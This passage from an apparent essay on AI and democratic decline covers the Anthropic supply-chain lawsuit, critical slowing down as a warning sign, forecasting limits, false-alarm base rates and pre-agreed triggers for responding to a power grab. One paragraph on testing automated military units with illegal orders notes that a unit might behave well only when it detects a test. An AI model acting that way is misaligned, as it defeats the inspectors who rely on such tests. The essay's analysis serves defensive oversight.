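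Both rulings can stand because the laws differ. The law in Lin's case covers sabotage by an "adversary", while the other covers "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The appeals court's majority held that the broader law does not require hostile intent, but the dissenting judge thought it did.

MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk* reports that the department has since stopped using Anthropic's products. Lin's injunction against the wider measures remains in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.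 Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The case could be an ordinary purchasing dispute, since Lin agreed that the department may choose its own suppliers and the government has argued its case in court. But the penalties went well beyond losing a contract and could deter other companies from refusing. Hegseth had told Anthropic that other suppliers never raised such concerns, so Anthropic's refusal did not leave the department without AI. Better evidence will come from whether other suppliers keep similar limits in their next contracts and whether officials comply if Anthropic wins.

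### Critical slowing down

The best-known candidate for a warning sign that works even when nobody knows what is causing a decline is critical slowing down, in which a system recovers more slowly from disturbances as it nears a tipping point. A ball in a deep valley rolls back quickly after a push. As the valley becomes shallower, the ball takes longer to return, and at the tipping point it does not return at all. *Phase Transitions and the Theory of Early Warning Indicators for Critical Transitions* (2021) explains that a system approaching such a point should fluctuate more widely (higher variance) and each measurement should be more similar to the one before it (higher autocorrelation).

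A small disturbance that shrinks at rate *λ* takes about 1/*λ* to fade. Under steady random shocks of strength *σ*, the variance is *σ*²/(2*λ*), and measurements a time *t* apart have an autocorrelation of e<sup>−*λt*</sup>. Recovery time, variance and autocorrelation all rise as *λ* approaches zero. In the lake model used earlier, recovery from a small shock takes about seven times as long when *b* is 0.44 as when it is 0.60, although the ruler's control is only slightly greater.

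The method has worked in a controlled experiment. Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually added predatory fish to a lake and reported in 2011 that warning signs appeared more than a year before the lake's food web finished changing.

Evidence from politics is much weaker. Chung, Chew and Lai (2016), in *Critical Transitions in Public Opinion*, report critical slowing down before a lasting shift in support for an American political party between 1980 and 2012. But that period includes only nine presidential elections, the researchers identified the signal after the shift, and a party can lose popularity without harm to democracy.

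The theory assumes that the valley flattens gradually, but a coup can push the ball out of a valley that has not changed. *Early warning signals* (2013) warns that some systems shift without slowing down, so researchers must first establish which kind they are studying. Titus and Gelbaum (2019), in *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*, show that variance and autocorrelation can even fall before a shift if the valley becomes narrower and steeper. A ruler who arrests protesters within hours might likewise make a country look stable when a shift is near.

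Political data are also scarce. With fifteen yearly democracy scores, the standard error of an autocorrelation of 0.5 is about 0.22, so a rise to 0.7 could easily be chance. Opinion polls are more frequent and might provide a different signal, the fragmentation of opinion. In simulations from *Regime change in a model for political opinion dynamics* (2026), opinion fragments well before a new view becomes dominant. However, people living under a dictatorship often hide their opinions from pollsters, which the simulations leave out.

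### Forecasts of regime decline

Forecasters usually learn from past declines in democracy. V-Dem has published estimates of each country's risk of falling into a lower category within two years, on a scale from liberal democracy to closed autocracy. Such estimates can show which countries deserve attention, but not when a takeover will happen.

*A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone et al., 2010) reported over 80% accuracy two years ahead, using a few simple measures such as regime type and infant mortality. The forecasts covered civil wars as well as collapses of democracy. *The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby et al., 2020) retested the model and found that it had performed best in 1995–2004, the period Goldstone's team had used to check it, and relatively poorly in later years. The causes of instability had apparently changed. AI could change them again if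 it lets rulers do without soldiers, and a model trained on rulers who needed them may then underestimate the risk.

The pattern of past changes also limits forecasting. *Critical dynamics govern the evolution of political regimes* (Uhlig, Pirker-Díaz and colleagues, 2026) analysed how countries' positions in V-Dem's data changed over time. It found long periods of little change and occasional very large moves. In part of the data, neither the waiting times nor the sizes of the moves had a stable average. A model in which countries wait for random periods and then take random steps reproduced the overall pattern of the last three decades well. Matching that pattern doesn't make it possible to predict which country will move next, and decades of calm in one country are weak evidence that it will stay calm.

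### Why only one alarm in four is right

Suppose that 4% of countries face a serious decline in any year, and that a test catches 80% of these declines but also gives a false alarm for 10% of the other countries. In 1,000 cases, each covering one country for one year, there would be 40 declines, and the test would catch 32. It would also give 96 false alarms in the other 960 cases, so only one in four of its 128 alarms would be right.

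Such a test is still useful. After an alarm, the chance of a decline rises from 4% to 25%, and without one it falls to just under 1%. Under the earlier rule for judges deciding whether to freeze a suspicious act, a 25% chance justifies a response if ignoring a real decline would do more than three times as much harm as reacting to a false alarm. Sending extra election observers easily meets that standard, but banning a party because of one alarm would be much harder to defend.

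| Test | Share of declines caught | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | 80% | 25% |
| Catches every decline | 100% | 29% |
| False alarms fall to 2% | 80% | 63% |
| False alarms rise to 20% | 80% | 14% |
| Two tests must agree | 64% | 73% |

Reducing false alarms improves the test's reliability far more than catching every decline would. Requiring two tests to agree also helps, but would miss more than a third of the declines. The 73% figure assumes that the two tests' mistakes are independent, but a war could make a government postpone an election and replace its generals for legitimate reasons, setting off both alarms.

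### Slow indices and rulers who manage them

V-Dem publishes its main report each March, covering events up to the end of the previous year. If a president took sole command of the army's AI systems in January, the report could not reflect this until fourteen months later. By then, the length of the tasks that AI can complete would have grown about elevenfold if it doubled every four months, as Anthropic has estimated. Even then, the country's score might not change, because V-Dem's electoral index measures elections and political freedoms, not who controls the army's software.

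Some signs are available much sooner. Lawfare, the legal publication that published Morse's article, tracks the American government's non-compliance in habeas corpus cases, where people challenge their detention. Observers could also track purchases of automated weapons and dismissals every month. Monthly figures are noisier, so observers would have more false alarms to check.

Rulers can also make the indicators look healthy once they know what observers measure. A president can hold an election on time after disqualifying her strongest opponent. She can keep a human approver for each drone strike but give him four seconds to decide, or appoint two approvers who both owe her their careers. Or she can stop publishing the figures. Missing data should therefore count as a bad sign, although a government may also fail to publish because it is poor or badly run.

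A practical test is harder to fake. Independent inspectors could send an automated unit a plainly illegal order during an exercise, without telling its commanders which order was the test. They could also remove one official's approval and check whether the unit still acts. Failing would be strong evidence of danger, but passing would not prove that the unit was safe, because it might behave well only when it detects a test.

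### Agreeing on a response in advance

Opponents can waste an early warning by arguing for months about what it means. They can avoid this by agreeing beforehand on which events will trigger a response and what that response will be. For example, a budget law could stop payments for automated units if auditors go fourteen days without access to the units' control software. Foreign governments could agree to halt exports of advanced chips if an election is sixty days overdue and no independent court has approved the delay.

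Because most alarms are false, the automatic part of the response should do little harm and be easy to reverse. One sign could start an inquiry, and a second could suspend funding for thirty days. Someone whom the ruler did not appoint should confirm each sign, so that she can't deny a real one and her opponents can't invent one. A president could evade a fixed limit by readmitting the auditors on the thirteenth day and excluding them again on the fifteenth. Counting the total days without access over a year would prevent this.

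Triggers are more dependable when money or authority lapses unless somebody renews it. The EU's Article 7 procedure against Hungary stalled because no vote was held, while the suspended EU funds expired without needing one. Orbán accepted those losses, so a trigger must also withhold something the ruler can't easily do without.
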